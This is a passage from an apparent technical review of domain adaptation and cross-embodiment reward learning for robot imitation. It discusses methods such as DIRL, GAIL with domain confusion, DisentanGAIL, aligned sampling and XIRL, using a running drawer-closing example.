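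A few digit and office datasets can't show how common these failures are. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson et al., 2023) includes more than 500 pairs of source and target distributions from images, tables and text. In its setting, called relaxed label shift, the label proportions can change along with the appearance of each class, as in the drawer example.

"RLSbench: Domain Adaptation Under Relaxed Label Shift" tested 13 popular domain-adaptation methods and found more widespread failures under changing label proportions than were previously known. It also added resampling and reweighting to existing methods. This often improved accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when label proportions differed greatly, and changed it by less than half a point when they did not differ. An engineer who doesn't know the target proportions therefore risks little by adding both steps.

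### A few target labels for a robot's camera

Even correct proportions do not ensure that each class aligns with its counterpart. *DIRL* (Tanwani, 2020) addresses this by labelling a few target images. It keeps the usual domain classifier and adds one for each class, so the encoder has to align target cups with source cups, for example. Another loss draws images of the same class together in feature space and pushes different classes apart. For unlabelled target images, the method uses the network's most confident predictions as provisional labels.

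The digit results help to separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the method. For transfer from MNIST to SVHN, domain confusion reached 19.4 per cent accuracy without target labels and 40.5 per cent with ten labelled images per class. DIRL reached 83.7 per cent with the same number of labels. For transfer from SVHN to MNIST, however, DIRL reached 90.3 per cent, while MCD, a method that compares two classifiers and needs no target labels, reached 97.8 per cent.

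Tanwani then applied the method to a mobile robot that picks objects off a floor and sorts them into bins. The source data were 20,000 simulated images of cluttered objects in 12 categories. He also collected 212 real images and used 127 labelled real examples for training.

| Training | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|
| Simulated images only | 26.8% |
| Simulated and real images mixed | 70.6% |
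| Domain confusion | 84.4% |
| Labelled real images only | 85.9% |
| MCD | 89.6% |
| DIRL | 91.0% |

The paper's headline improvement, from 26.8 to 91.0 per cent, compares DIRL with a network trained without any real images. DIRL beat the network trained only on the labelled real images by 5.1 points. Domain confusion did slightly worse than that network despite the 20,000 extra images. If the 127 training examples came from the 212 real images, at most 85 were left for testing, so DIRL's 1.4-point lead over MCD is weak evidence that it is better.

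In trials on the robot, the system recognised 89.4 per cent of objects correctly and picked up identified objects in 86.5 per cent of attempts. This shows that a robot can act on features aligned in this way, but the experiment did not test label shift, because Tanwani balanced the classes in his training batches and did not vary their proportions between runs. DIRL also adds several components at once, so its lead over domain confusion does not measure the effect of conditional alignment alone.

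For the drawer, the equivalent would be to label ten gripper frames at each of ten progress levels, or 100 frames in all. That is practical if someone can produce frames of the later levels before the gripper has learned to reach them.

### From classes to progress

In digit classification, mistaking a 3 for a 4 lowers accuracy as much as mistaking it for a 9. Task progress has an order, so the size of an error matters, and accuracy can be a poor guide to the quality of a reward.

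Suppose the hand and the gripper both cover ten levels of drawer progress evenly, and we delete 70 per cent of the hand's frames in the lower five levels, as Tachet des Combes and colleagues did with the lower digits. The upper five levels then account for 77 per cent of the hand's frames but 50 per cent of the gripper's. If the features align perfectly and the predictor classifies every hand frame correctly, it must misclassify at least 27 per cent of the gripper's frames.

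Two encoders would satisfy these conditions. One moves 54 per cent of the gripper's frames from each lower level up by five levels and leaves the rest in place. The other keeps all the gripper's frames in order and matches them to the hand's frames by rank.

| Encoder | Gripper frames at the right level | Average error | Average prediction as the drawer closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves some frames up by five levels | 73% | 1.35 levels | Falls from 7.7 at level 5 to 6 at level 6 |
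| Keeps frames in order | 19% | 1.35 levels | Rises throughout |

The first encoder would score much higher on a classification benchmark, but the second gives a better reward. With the first, the average reward drops as the drawer passes the halfway point and doesn't recover until level 8, so a gripper that explores in small steps might stop at level 5. Training on real drawer videos may produce an encoder more like the second, because neighbouring levels look alike and each video passes through them in sequence. The digits have no such sequence, so these experiments cannot show which kind of error a progress encoder would make.

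The image experiments also keep the target proportions fixed during training, which gives the estimated weights time to settle. Misclassifying a 3 as a 5 does not change the number of 3s in a test set, but a gripper that receives too much reward at level 5 will spend more time there. If the gripper stayed at level 5, the first encoder's error rate on its new frames would be 54 per cent instead of 27, with no change to the encoder.

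## Simulated imitation experiments with adversarially aligned features

In simulated imitation, the learner's frames change with its behaviour, which provides feedback that fixed photographs lack. The simulator also computes the true reward, so researchers can withhold it during training and use it afterwards to score the learner.

### A discriminator's output as the reward

Most of these experiments build on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. Training alternates between two steps. A discriminator learns to separate the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner then practises behaviour that the discriminator attributes to the expert. Burnwal and colleagues derive the reward that an ideal discriminator would give. If the expert visits state s with frequency μ_E(s) and the learner visits it with frequency μ_L(s), the reward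 is

r(s) = log( μ_E(s) / μ_L(s) )

The reward is the log ratio of a frame's frequency in the expert's data to its frequency in the learner's, so it does not measure progress directly. Suppose the drawer is shut in 50 per cent of the expert's frames and 10 per cent of the learner's. A frame with a shut drawer gets a reward of log 5, or about 1.6, and any other frame gets about −0.6, which encourages the learner to shut the drawer. Once the drawer is shut in half of the learner's frames too, every frame gets 0. If that share rises to 90 per cent, a frame with a shut drawer gets −0.6 and one with an open drawer gets 1.6, which pushes the learner back towards the expert's 50 per cent.

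The formula assumes that the discriminator receives states in a form that both bodies share. A discriminator given raw images can tell the two bodies apart by appearance alone, so researchers added feature alignment.

### Domain confusion across cameras, colours and arm lengths

Stadie and colleagues split the discriminator into an encoder and two classifiers. One classifier estimates the probability that an expert produced the behaviour, and the learner receives that probability as its reward. The other predicts the domain, and a gradient reversal layer trains the encoder to make that prediction harder. The domain classifier receives the features of one frame, but the expertise classifier receives those of two frames, four time steps apart, because a still image often doesn't show whether an agent is approaching its goal. In *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning*, Klein, Singla and colleagues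 (2023) give the example of an agent that must run clockwise round a circle, which a single frame cannot distinguish from one running anticlockwise.

The 2017 experiments used three tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator.

| Task | Goal | Differences between the domains |
|---|---|---|
| Point | Move a point to a target | Camera angle (about 40 degrees), target colour |
| Reacher | Move the tip of a two-joint arm to a target | Camera angle (about 40 degrees), target colour, arm lengths |
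| Pendulum | Keep a pole balanced | Pole colour |

Only the reacher's body changes, and only in its proportions.

Stadie and colleagues recorded both an expert and a non-expert in the expert's domain so that the expertise label would not be identical to the domain label. The learner's domain still has no expert frames. Each trajectory is labeled by whether an expert produced it, so the learner's own trajectories count as non-expert, however good they become.

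If successes and failures are equally common in the expert's recordings, 50 per cent of frames in the expert's domain are labelled "expert", and none are in the other domain. With perfectly aligned single-frame features, any classifier that uses one frame at a time would then have a joint error of at least 0.50. Without the failures, the minimum would be 1. If the two domains have equal numbers of frames, including the failures reduces the information that the "expert" label gives about the domain from 1 bit to 0.31 bits.

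The failures are also useful late in training. Suppose the learner succeeds every time and its features match the expert's. Two thirds of the success frames come from the learner, so the discriminator gives each success frame a 1/3 probability of coming from the expert. Frames that look like failures get a probability of 0. The reward is still higher for success, whereas the ordinary GAIL reward would be flat.

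The method learned reasonable policies on all three tasks, averaged over five runs. Training was unstable at first, which Stadie and colleagues blame on domain confusion disrupting the reward, but the variation shrank later. Performance fell on every task when they removed domain confusion, which they call essential. Removing the second frame made only a small difference. A policy trained in the expert's domain failed badly when they applied it directly in the learner's.

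The experiments also varied the weight on domain confusion. With a low weight, learning was slower and the features still revealed the domain. With a high weight, training destroyed information so quickly that the discriminator could not recover an accurate reward. The lower bound on joint error predicts such a trade-off, but strong adversarial training can also fail because it is unstable, and the sweep does not separate the two causes. The sweep also would not help an engineer choose a weight for a real robot, because it compares final policies by their true reward, which the engineer would not have.

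### Information lost with a change of camera

The pendulum task changes only a colour because the method failed when the camera changed. The scene has no target, and Stadie and colleagues concluded that the domain-invariant features retained too little information. The method handled camera changes better in the point task, where final reward fell roughly linearly as the angle between the views grew, while results for the reacher were more erratic.

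A theorem by Klein and colleagues shows how missing information limits imitation. Let φ be a list of numbers describing the true state, let the reward be a weighted sum w·φ whose weight vector has length at most 1, and let the camera show Aφ for some matrix A. If the learner's observed features, totalled over time, are on average within ε of the expert's, their total rewards differ by less than

ε / σ + ρD

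Here σ is the smallest factor by which the camera scales any change it shows, ρ measures how much the reward depends on changes the camera hides completely, and D is the largest difference in total φ between any two policies.

For the drawer, we assume the reward depends only on how far it has moved. If the camera shows movement at a tenth of its true size, a mismatch of 0.02 in the observed features can correspond to a difference of 0.2 in the reward. If the camera looks straight at the drawer front and shows no depth, ρ is 1 and the bound allows the largest possible difference in reward. An encoder that discards depth to align the features would have the same effect.

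The theorem addresses the easier version of the problem, because it compares the expert and the learner from the same viewpoints. It also requires the rewards and views to be linear. Klein and colleagues prove that if either is non-linear, the learner can match the expert exactly in every view and still lose an unbounded share of the expert's performance, even when the views together contain all the relevant information.

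### Limiting domain information instead of removing it

Removing all domain information from the features can also remove information about expertise. Cetin and Celiktutan's method, DisentanGAIL, therefore limits how much domain information the features can carry, with different limits for two sets of data. The task data consist of the expert's demonstrations and the learner's recent frames. The prior data show both bodies acting at random, without attempting the task.

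A separate network T estimates the information. It takes a frame's features z and a domain label d and outputs a score, which gives a lower bound:

I(Z; d) ≥ E[T(z, d)] − log E[exp T(z, d′)]

The first average uses each frame's real label, while the second uses a label d′ drawn at random. If the features are unrelated to the domain, T cannot score real pairs above random ones, and the bound is at most zero. Training T to raise the bound brings it closer to the true value.

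On the task data, the limit on domain information is 0.99 bits. With equal numbers of frames from each domain, a full bit would identify the domain of every frame, and the discriminator could ignore progress. Below 1 bit, some frames remain ambiguous, so the discriminator can gain by also using progress. The limit alone is very loose, since a classifier can still identify the domain of at least 99.5 per cent of frames from features with 0.99 bits of domain information. Training penalises domain information more strongly than the limit suggests, because the penalty is proportional to all the estimated information, including the part below the limit, and its weight falls only when the estimate drops below half the limit.

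The limit on the prior data is 0.001 bits. Removing nearly all domain information is safer here because two bodies acting at random should show similar levels of progress, so progress information need not be removed with it. If random movement mostly leaves the drawer open for both bodies, this limit also rules out a simple reversal, in which the gripper's open drawers would have the same features as the hand's shut drawers.

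Cetin and Celiktutan explicitly assume that task progress matches, but this assumption could fail. A flailing hand may knock the drawer shut more often than a gripper that can barely reach it. Random behaviour also rarely reaches the last stages of a task, so the limit has little effect on the features of a shut drawer.

### Benefits and costs of domain confusion

The tests cover six simulated tasks, scored so that 0 matches random behaviour and 1 matches the expert. The learner's policy receives its own true state and only the discriminator uses images, so a low score suggests a poor reward. The table shows results for domains that differ in both body and appearance.

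| Task | Change of body | Both limits | Task-data limit only | Domain confusion | No regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Extra arm segment | 0.860 | 0.578 | 0.523 | 0.186 |
| Inverted Pendulum | Extra pole segment | 0.918 | 0.887 | 0.786 | 0.682 |
| Hopper (one-legged) | Extra thigh joint | 0.749 | 0.622 | 0.619 | 0.543 |
| Half-Cheetah (two-legged) | Immobile feet | 0.712 | 0.660 | 0.486 | 0.247 |
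| Pusher (robot arm) | Segment sizes and hand | 0.901 | 0.677 | 0.747 | 0.657 |
| Striker (robot arm) | Segment sizes | 0.921 | 0.707 | 0.554 | 0.504 |

Domain confusion scored higher than no regularisation on all six tasks, but some of the improvement may come from extra data. The version with domain confusion also trained on the prior data, as examples of failure, while the unregularised version did not. On Striker, the improvement was only 0.05, and the reported spread for domain confusion across five runs was 0.134.

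Comparing domain confusion with the full method is fairer, because both had the prior data. Domain confusion scored lower on every task, by 0.13 to 0.37. It is also fair to compare the version with only the task-data limit to the unregularised version, because neither used prior data. In that comparison, the loose limit helped on every task.

Domain confusion may hurt performance even when the expert and learner share the same body and camera. On Reacher in this setting, the version with domain confusion scored 0.894, against 0.988 without regularisation. The evidence is modest because the spread was again 0.134 and both versions matched the expert on the corresponding pendulum test.

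A better test of how much limiting the task data reduces performance changes only that limit. When both body and appearance differed, the scores were as follows.

| Limit on domain information (bits) | Reacher | Inverted Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.860 | 0.918 |
| 0.75 | 0.897 | 0.772 |
| 0.50 | 0.837 | 0.790 |
| 0.25 | 0.848 | 0.720 |
| 0.01 | 0.576 | 0.630 |

Tighter limits also reduced the estimated information in the features about the true reward. The Reacher scores stay steady until the last step. Cetin and Celiktutan's explanation, which fits the theory, is that an exploring Reacher arm passes through a wide range of states, some close to the target, so progress reveals less about which agent is in view. The encoder can therefore keep more progress information before it exceeds the limit.

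Domain confusion therefore often helped, but enforcing invariance too strongly made results worse. The size of either effect is uncertain, partly because each score is the best a run had reached so far, so the tables would not show whether a reward became worse late in training.

Much of the difficulty on Reacher came from the camera. With domain confusion, the score was 0.867 when only the body changed and 0.550 when only the camera changed, with a tilt of 14.1 degrees. The bodies in these tests are also much more alike than a hand and a gripper. The original 2017 program scored 0.235 on Reacher with both changes and −0.020 on Pusher, while the newer program with domain confusion scored 0.523 and 0.747. Much of the improvement must therefore come from other parts of the system, such as the reinforcement-learning algorithm.

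Cetin and Celiktutan also took four frames from the learner and found the expert frames with the closest encoder features. With both limits, the matched frames for Pusher and Striker showed the object and the hand in similar places. With domain confusion, the object's position agreed less consistently. These examples illustrate the difference, but four frames are too few to measure it.

### Domain information that the estimator misses

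A low estimate of domain information does not prove that the features contain little of it. The encoder is trained against one estimator network. If that network gets stuck at a poor solution, the encoder can represent the domain in a form that the estimator does not detect but the discriminator can use. Cetin and Celiktutan call this domain information disguising.

For example, an encoder could output the drawer's progress to two decimal places and use the third for the domain, with a 1 for the hand and a 2 for the gripper. A smooth estimator would treat 0.501 and 0.502 as nearly equal and find almost no domain information. But a discriminator sensitive to small changes could use the third digit to give the gripper a low reward at every stage.

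DisentanGAIL has two defences. It trains two estimators independently and uses the higher estimate, so the encoder benefits only if both estimates are too low. It also applies spectral normalisation to the discriminator, which limits how much a small change in the features can alter its output. In the example, this would make the third digit almost useless.

Without either defence, the score with body and appearance changed fell from 0.860 to 0.763 on Reacher and from 0.918 to 0.750 on the pendulum. The second estimator seemed to matter slightly more. These differences are about as large as the spread between runs, but they go in the same direction on both tasks.

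### Replaying the same actions in every domain

A third approach rewards closeness to a goal in feature space, much as XIRL does. Han, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs*, give a simulated robot arm an image of the desired result g and use the reward

r(s, g) = −‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖

The arm practises in three versions of each scene, which differ in background, table surface and the look of the objects. Because its policy acts on images, a different background changes its actions, and the arm visits different states in each version. One version might contribute mostly images of open doors and another mostly images of shut ones. Matching the overall feature distributions would then match some open-door states with shut-door states.

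Han and colleagues therefore collect matched frames, which they call aligned sampling:

1. Choose a recorded trajectory from one version of the scene.
2. Replay the same sequence of actions in each of the other versions.
3. Treat frames that follow the same actions as showing the same state.
4. Draw a small batch of these frames, and train the encoder so that the batch has the same average features in every version.

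The third step works because the simulation is nearly deterministic. The fourth step compares averages, as maximum mean discrepancy does, but it can detect a reversal that ordinary distribution matching misses. Suppose progress is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, the feature is a single number, and each batch has B frames. The expected squared difference between the two batch averages is as follows.

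| Encoder | Batches drawn separately | Batches of matched frames |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1/(6B) | 0 |
| Reversed in one domain | 1/(6B) | 1/(3B) |

With separate batches, an encoder that reverses progress in one version has the same loss as one that doesn't. With matched batches, a drawer that is a tenth shut in one version is a tenth shut in the other, so a reversal produces a difference in almost every batch. Han and colleagues average random functions of the features instead of the features, and they prove under mild assumptions that the loss cannot be zero when matched frames have different features. The signal weakens as batches grow, which is a reason to keep them small.

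The aim is "perfect alignment", in which two frames from any two versions have the same features if and only if they show the same underlying state. The "if" condition removes differences in appearance, while the "only if" condition excludes encoders that erase or merge states, including the constant encoder, which class-conditional invariance allows. To encourage the second condition, another loss pushes the features of randomly chosen frames apart, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct each image from its features.

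Replayed trajectories made up only 15 per cent of the collected data. Han and colleagues added the method to Skew-Fit, an earlier algorithm in which a robot practises reaching goals it sets for itself, and tested it against moving video backgrounds absent from training. The table gives the average remaining error over seven runs. The last column gives the error for Skew-Fit trained in a single version of the scene, which shows roughly how small the error can be.

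| Task | Error measured | Skew-Fit | With aligned frames | Single version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Hand distance | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.055 |
| Door | Angle | 0.194 | 0.106 | 0.057 |
| Push | Puck distance | 0.086 | 0.069 | 0.054 |
| Pickup | Object distance | 0.037 | 0.028 | 0.020 |

Errors fell by 20 to 45 per cent. Han and colleagues put the reduction at around 40 to 65 per cent relative to the single-version result.

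Their ablation on the door task is the most direct test of marginal alignment in these three studies. When they applied the same matching loss to ordinary frames instead of replayed ones, the arm learned poorly even in the training scenes, because the features mixed different states. It also did worse in new scenes than a version with no matching loss. Removing only the loss that pushes features apart left training performance nearly unchanged but raised the error in new scenes.

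This result does not isolate the effect of the reward, however, because the policy also uses the encoder's features. If those features do not distinguish an open door from a shut one, the policy will choose poor actions even if the reward is correct.

Replaying actions also requires a shared action space, so it would suit one gripper filmed by two cameras or the same arm in two rooms. A gripper could not carry out commands meant for fingers, even if human video recorded them. The domains in Han and colleagues' experiments differ only in appearance.

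### What has replaced full invariance

Some newer methods keep adversarial alignment but add losses that preserve information. Burnwal and colleagues describe one by Choi and colleagues, who showed that ignoring domain information also loses relevant information. Kim and colleagues take a similar approach in DIFF-IL (2025), which they demonstrate with a simulated cheetah that learns from a two-legged walker. They align single frames and then sequences of four. They also require a decoder for each domain to reconstruct the original image from its features. When the other domain's decoder turns those features into an image, the encoder must be able to recover the features from it.

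Both requirements make erasure harder, but neither rules out a reversal. Suppose the encoder maps both an image of a gripper with the drawer at 0.7 and an image of a hand with the drawer at 0.3 to the same feature, 0.3. The gripper's decoder can learn to draw the drawer at 0.7 whenever it receives 0.3, so reconstruction succeeds. The round trip also succeeds, because the decoder turns the hand image's feature into a picture of a gripper with the drawer at 0.7, which the encoder maps back to 0.3.

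DIFF-IL also grades the reward by time. When expert and random behaviour barely overlap, a discriminator can give nearly full marks to anything slightly different from random movement. Kim and colleagues therefore train a second classifier on source frames, with the label

y_t = (t/H + 1) / 2

for the expert frame at step t of a video of length H, and 0 for random behaviour. The expert's labels rise from 0.5 to 1, so later stages earn more. No target frames have these labels, and the order carries over to the learner only if the features already match the right states.

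*State-Conditional Adversarial Learning* (2025) makes a more basic change. Liu and Cao give the domain classifier both the features z and the true state x. If Q is an ideal classifier's probability that a pair came from the source, its odds are

Q / (1 − Q) = [ P_S(z | x) / P_T(z | x) ] × [ P_S(x) / P_T(x) ]

The second bracket is the ratio of how often a state occurs in one domain to how often it occurs in the other. Liu and Cao estimate this ratio separately and divide it out, which leaves only the difference between features at the same state. In the drawer example, where x is progress, the second bracket would be 5 for a shut drawer that appears in 50 per cent of hand frames and 10 per cent of gripper frames. After the correction, this imbalance no longer drives changes in the encoder's features.

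The paper proves that if features match at every state, a policy imitates its expert equally well in both domains, because the same features lead to the same actions and so to the same next states. Its bound for imperfect alignment is less informative because it includes the divergence between the raw images at each state, which is infinite if one domain produces images that the other never could.

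In a racing simulator, Liu and Cao trained 20 driving agents in visually different source domains until each had almost no source error. Agents with a smaller conditional mismatch drove better in the target domain, and the correlation was strong. An engineer could use such a measure to compare encoders when source error no longer distinguishes between them. But the method needs a state measurement for every target image. The experiment also kept the car's dynamics identical in both domains and tested a driving policy rather than a learned reward.

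*LACE* (2026) likewise aligns human and robot images only when they correspond in meaning, relying on structural similarity between the two bodies. It assumes that the human and robot share an action space, so it addresses differences in appearance but not in movement.

*Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) uses the robot's own experience to estimate which of the expert's transitions the robot can perform, and gives the others less influence on the reward. This would help if the hand shuts the drawer faster than the gripper can move, but not with the pause at half shut, when the gripper has to reposition its arm. The hand never does this, so the expert's data has no repositioning frames to give more weight to, and a discriminator could still score this necessary step as a mistake.

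## Reward-learning experiments that align videos by temporal order

Videos of successful attempts at a task usually show its stages in the same order, whatever body performs it. This order can help match individual frames across videos without comparing overall feature distributions. The robot that will use the reward doesn't have to supply any of these frames, so training doesn't push an unskilled learner's features towards an expert's.

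### Temporal cycle-consistency

Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning*, developed the training loss that XIRL later adopted. They used it on videos of people pouring drinks and playing sports, without labels for matching frames. For one hand video and one gripper video, it works as follows:

1. Pick a hand frame at time t and compute its features u.
2. Compare u with the features v_j of every gripper frame. Average the gripper's features, giving frame j a weight proportional to exp(−‖u − v_j‖²). The result is the soft nearest neighbour of u.
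3. Compare this average with every hand frame in the same way, which gives each hand frame k a weight β_k.
4. Use these weights to average the times of the hand frames: μ = Σ β_k k.
5. Update the encoder to lower (μ − t)².

The loss is zero if the cycle returns to its starting time. Steps 2 and 3 use weighted averages because choosing the nearest frame would give no gradient for training.

Dwibedi and colleagues got better results when they also penalised cycles that returned to a wide spread of times. To measure alignment, they matched each frame to its nearest neighbour in another video and used Kendall's tau to score how often pairs of frames stayed in order. Tau is 1 if every pair stays in order and −1 if every pair is reversed. On the pouring videos, it was 0.85 with the extra penalty and 0.61 without it. XIRL uses the version without the penalty and measures time as a fraction of the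 video's length.

The loss rules out some of the bad encoders in the constructed examples. Suppose both bodies close the drawer at a steady speed, the hand's feature equals its progress, and each step of the cycle finds the exact nearest frames and averages any ties. A constant encoder serves as a comparison.

| Gripper's feature as the drawer closes | Average cycle loss |
|---|---|
| Constant, with the same constant for the hand | 1/12 |
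| Rises to 1 at half shut, then falls to 0 | 1/24 |
| Falls from 1 to 0 | 0 |
| Rises from 0 to 1 | 0 |

All four encoders align the overall distributions perfectly. Cycle-consistency penalises the constant encoder and the fold, but not the reversal. With the reversed encoder, a cycle that starts with the drawer at 0.3 in the hand's video passes through 0.7 in the gripper's video and returns to 0.3. This incurs no penalty because the loss depends on where the cycle ends and doesn't compare times between the two videos.

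The choice between the last two encoders therefore depends mostly on appearance. If both videos come from the same camera, two open drawers look alike, and a pretrained network will probably give them similar features from the start. This initial similarity could disappear if the cameras are on opposite sides of the desk. Appearance can also mislead. Wang and colleagues point out that states that look alike across bodies may differ in whether the task is complete. A reversal is easy to detect if there are successful videos of both bodies, because their final frames would have very different features.

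Other alignment losses can erase information when used alone. *Learning by Aligning Videos in Time* (2021) minimises an alignment loss between two whole videos. This loss can lead to trivial solutions by itself, so the method adds a term that keeps neighbouring frames close in feature space and distant frames apart.

### XIRL's tests on new bodies

In 2021, Zakka and colleagues tested the loss as a source of rewards in X-MAGICAL, a two-dimensional simulation where an agent must push three pieces of debris into a target zone. The agent has one of four bodies: a short, medium or long stick, or a round gripper with two moving arms. They trained an expert for each body with the true reward and kept 1,000 videos of successful attempts from each.

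For the main tests, they trained the encoder on three bodies and used the resulting reward to train the fourth. The policy received the positions of the agent and debris directly, so only the reward depended on images. They compared XIRL with three other learned rewards:

- A goal classifier learns to distinguish the last frame of each video from earlier frames.
- A time-contrastive network brings neighbouring frames of one video together in feature space and pushes others apart, but never compares two videos.
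- LIFS brings together frames from different bodies at the same fraction of their videos, and uses reconstruction to discourage a constant encoder.

XIRL transferred to the new bodies significantly better than all three. Agents trained with it also needed no more practice than agents trained on the true reward, and sometimes less, probably because the true reward changes only when a piece of debris enters or leaves the zone. Zakka and colleagues report these results as learning curves averaged over five runs, without a table of final success rates. Training lasted 75,000 steps for the long stick, 225,000 for the medium stick, and 500,000 for the short stick and gripper.

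The comparison with LIFS suggests why flexible timing matters. The average demonstration took 48 steps for the long stick and 111 for the gripper, and the demonstrations differed in more than speed. With the drawer timings given earlier, LIFS would pair the two videos at their midpoints, when the hand has not yet moved the drawer but the gripper has half closed it, whereas cycle-consistency does not require that pairing. But LIFS also needed early stopping to avoid collapse, so timing may not explain all of XIRL's advantage.

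Zakka and colleagues also trained SimCLR, a standard image-representation method, on the same demonstrations without aligning the videos. It did poorly on the long and medium sticks, which is evidence that training on the task's images alone was not enough.

### From human videos to a simulated arm

In a separate test, the encoder learned from real videos of people pushing a puck, and a simulated Sawyer robot arm used the resulting reward to learn the same task. Nobody paired human frames with robot frames. The arm needed less practice with this reward than with a reward for success alone or with RLV, an earlier method that combines adversarial training with human-labelled pairs of frames. The comparison with RLV is less certain because Zakka and colleagues took RLV's results from a paper that used a different implementation of the reinforcement-learning algorithm. They did not train a policy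 on a physical robot.

They also plotted the reward for a failed attempt to open a drawer, in which the arm hit the drawer and earned partial reward for approaching it. This reward is useful guidance for a learner, but the drawer had not moved, so the reward was not measuring the change to the object.

In a harder set of real videos, nine kinds of hands and tools move five pens into one cup and then into another. Videos averaged 10.8 seconds for a five-fingered hand and 38.1 seconds for a set of clamps. In one failed attempt, a hand left the pens in the first cup and finished with roughly half the reward of a successful attempt. That reward is sensible for a task with two similar stages, but Zakka and colleagues did not use these videos to train a policy.

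### Frames at one third and two thirds complete

The bodies in the sweeping task differ in strategy as well as speed. Zakka and colleagues report that the long stick can sweep all the debris at once, while the short stick and gripper often have to move one piece at a time. They do not report how often each body has one or two pieces in the zone, so the shares below are invented.

| Debris in the zone | Long stick's frames | Gripper's frames |
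|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 30% |
| One piece | 0% | 30% |
| Two pieces | 0% | 30% |
| All three | 10% | 10% |

Suppose marginal alignment is perfect and a progress predictor is exactly right for the stick. The predictor can output only 0 or 1, so it is wrong about every gripper frame where progress is one third or two thirds. At best, the encoder gives those frames the features of stick frames with no debris in the zone. The gripper would then receive no reward until it delivered the third piece, and the predictor's mean absolute error on gripper frames would be 0.30, the minimum that the Wasserstein bound allows.

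The result can be worse if the stick waits at the end. If 25 per cent of its frames show all three pieces in the zone, at least 15 per cent of the gripper's frames must show an unfinished task but have the features of a finished one. An encoder that preserved order would give those features to half of the frames with two pieces in the zone. The gripper could then receive full reward in some states where one piece is still outside.

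Cycle-consistency penalises these mergers because the cycle has to return to the right time in the gripper's video. If every gripper frame before completion had the same features, a cycle from any of them would return to the middle of that period, and the average squared error would be 0.9²/12, or about 0.068. If the features distinguished zero, one and two pieces, and each cycle returned to the correct stage, the error would be 0.3²/12, or 0.0075.

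When a stick sweeps all the debris at once, none of its frames exactly matches a gripper frame with one piece in the zone. However, the soft nearest neighbour is an average, so it can lie between an unfinished stick frame and a finished one. Frames of the stick moving debris towards the zone may also provide intermediate features. Neither the averaging nor these frames guarantee a correct match, and the averages still depend partly on how many frames show each stage. But the loss does not require the gripper to spend the same share of its time at each stage as the stick does.

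The loss can fall further if the encoder also distinguishes frames within a stage. While the gripper returns for its second piece, the debris count stays at one, but the gripper's position shows how far it has travelled. Encoding that position helps the cycle end at the right time. Training therefore favours features that indicate elapsed time as well as changes to the debris.

In *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) found that XIRL trained on successful videos gave positive reward signals throughout the task, even while an agent moved away from the goal zone to collect more blocks. This probably helped the agent learn to go back for them.

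### Failed attempts and repeated states

Temporal order gives a useful correspondence only if the videos reach the same outcome, pass through similar stages in the same order, and do not return to earlier states. Suppose one hand video shows a drawer closing fully and another ends with it only 30 per cent shut. Stretching the second video to match the first gives the partly shut drawer the features of a fully shut one. Marginal alignment makes the same kind of error when two bodies cover different ranges of progress.

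When two videos show the same body, the encoder must give identical images identical features, which limits the error. But it can reduce its loss by using small differences between the images, and videos of different bodies contain many more differences it can use.

Repeated states cause another problem. If the task is to put a cup in a drawer, the drawer is half open once before the cup goes in and once afterwards. An encoder that detects only the drawer cannot distinguish these two moments, so it cannot reliably return to the right one, but an encoder that also detects the cup may. Dwibedi and colleagues warn that Kendall's tau has a similar weakness because it assumes that frames do not repeat. The next section covers matching rules that allow for revisited or unmatched frames.

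When two videos show the stages of a task in different orders, a frame in one may have no true counterpart in the other. If one person shuts the left drawer before the right and another does the reverse, their half-finished states differ. Treating those states as equal progress is harmless if each drawer counts as half the task, but wrong if the left drawer has to be shut first.

### Rewards from mixed-quality demonstrations

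Mattson and colleagues tested what happens when many demonstrations fail. They added random actions to expert policies in the sweeping task and collected 200 training videos for each of three bodies, divided evenly by how many blocks reached the zone. They then used the learned rewards to train the medium stick, which was not in the encoder's training data.

When trained on 200 successful videos per body, XIRL consistently learned to push all three blocks into the zone. When trained on the same number of mixed-quality videos, it failed to get even one block close. The researchers computed the goal point for the mixed-quality version from known examples of the finished state, so a wrong goal point cannot explain the failure. They suggest that cycle-consistency aligned the endings of failed and successful videos. In a plotted example, the reward rose sharply near the end of a failed attempt.

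They compared three ways of using human feedback about video quality:

- For pairwise preferences, a person says which of two videos is better, and a network learns a reward that explains the choices.
- For triplets, a person ranks three videos, and the encoder learns to place the best closer to the second-best than the second-best is to the worst.
- For buckets, a person grades each video, and cycle-consistency then aligns only videos with similar grades.

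The labels came from the true reward, so the experiment did not test the effects of human mistakes or disagreement. The table shows how closely each reward's ranking of 400 new videos of the medium stick matched the true ranking, as measured by Kendall's tau.

| Reward | Training videos | Kendall's tau | Pairs ranked correctly | Performance of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL | Successful | 0.78 | 84% | Best |
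| XIRL | Mixed | 0.61 | 75% | Worst |
| Goal classifier | Mixed | 0.61 | 76% | Poor |
| Pairwise preferences | Mixed | 0.80 | 85% | Good |
| Triplets | Mixed | 0.44 | 67% | Poor |
| Buckets | Mixed | 0.52 | 71% | Good |

The buckets' success supports the explanation based on mismatched endings. Videos in the same bucket have similar outcomes, so temporal order is more likely to match states at the same stage. The method used about 600 grades, compared with 5,000 pairwise preferences. But it did worse than XIRL trained only on successful videos, and the grades contained information about progress that ordinary XIRL does not need.

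A reward's accuracy in ranking complete videos poorly predicted how well agents learned from it. The bucket reward ranked videos less accurately than XIRL trained on the same mixed data, but produced a much better policy. The pairwise reward ranked them most accurately, but gave agents little guidance between deliveries. Agents trained on it tried to push in as many blocks as possible at once and often gained little by returning for the last one.

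The transfer test was also fairly easy, because the medium stick has the same actions as the short and long sticks and a length between theirs. XIRL's tau was 0.78 for this body and between 0.72 and 0.81 for the three training bodies. Transfer from a human hand to a gripper would involve a larger change in appearance and movement.

### General-purpose progress models

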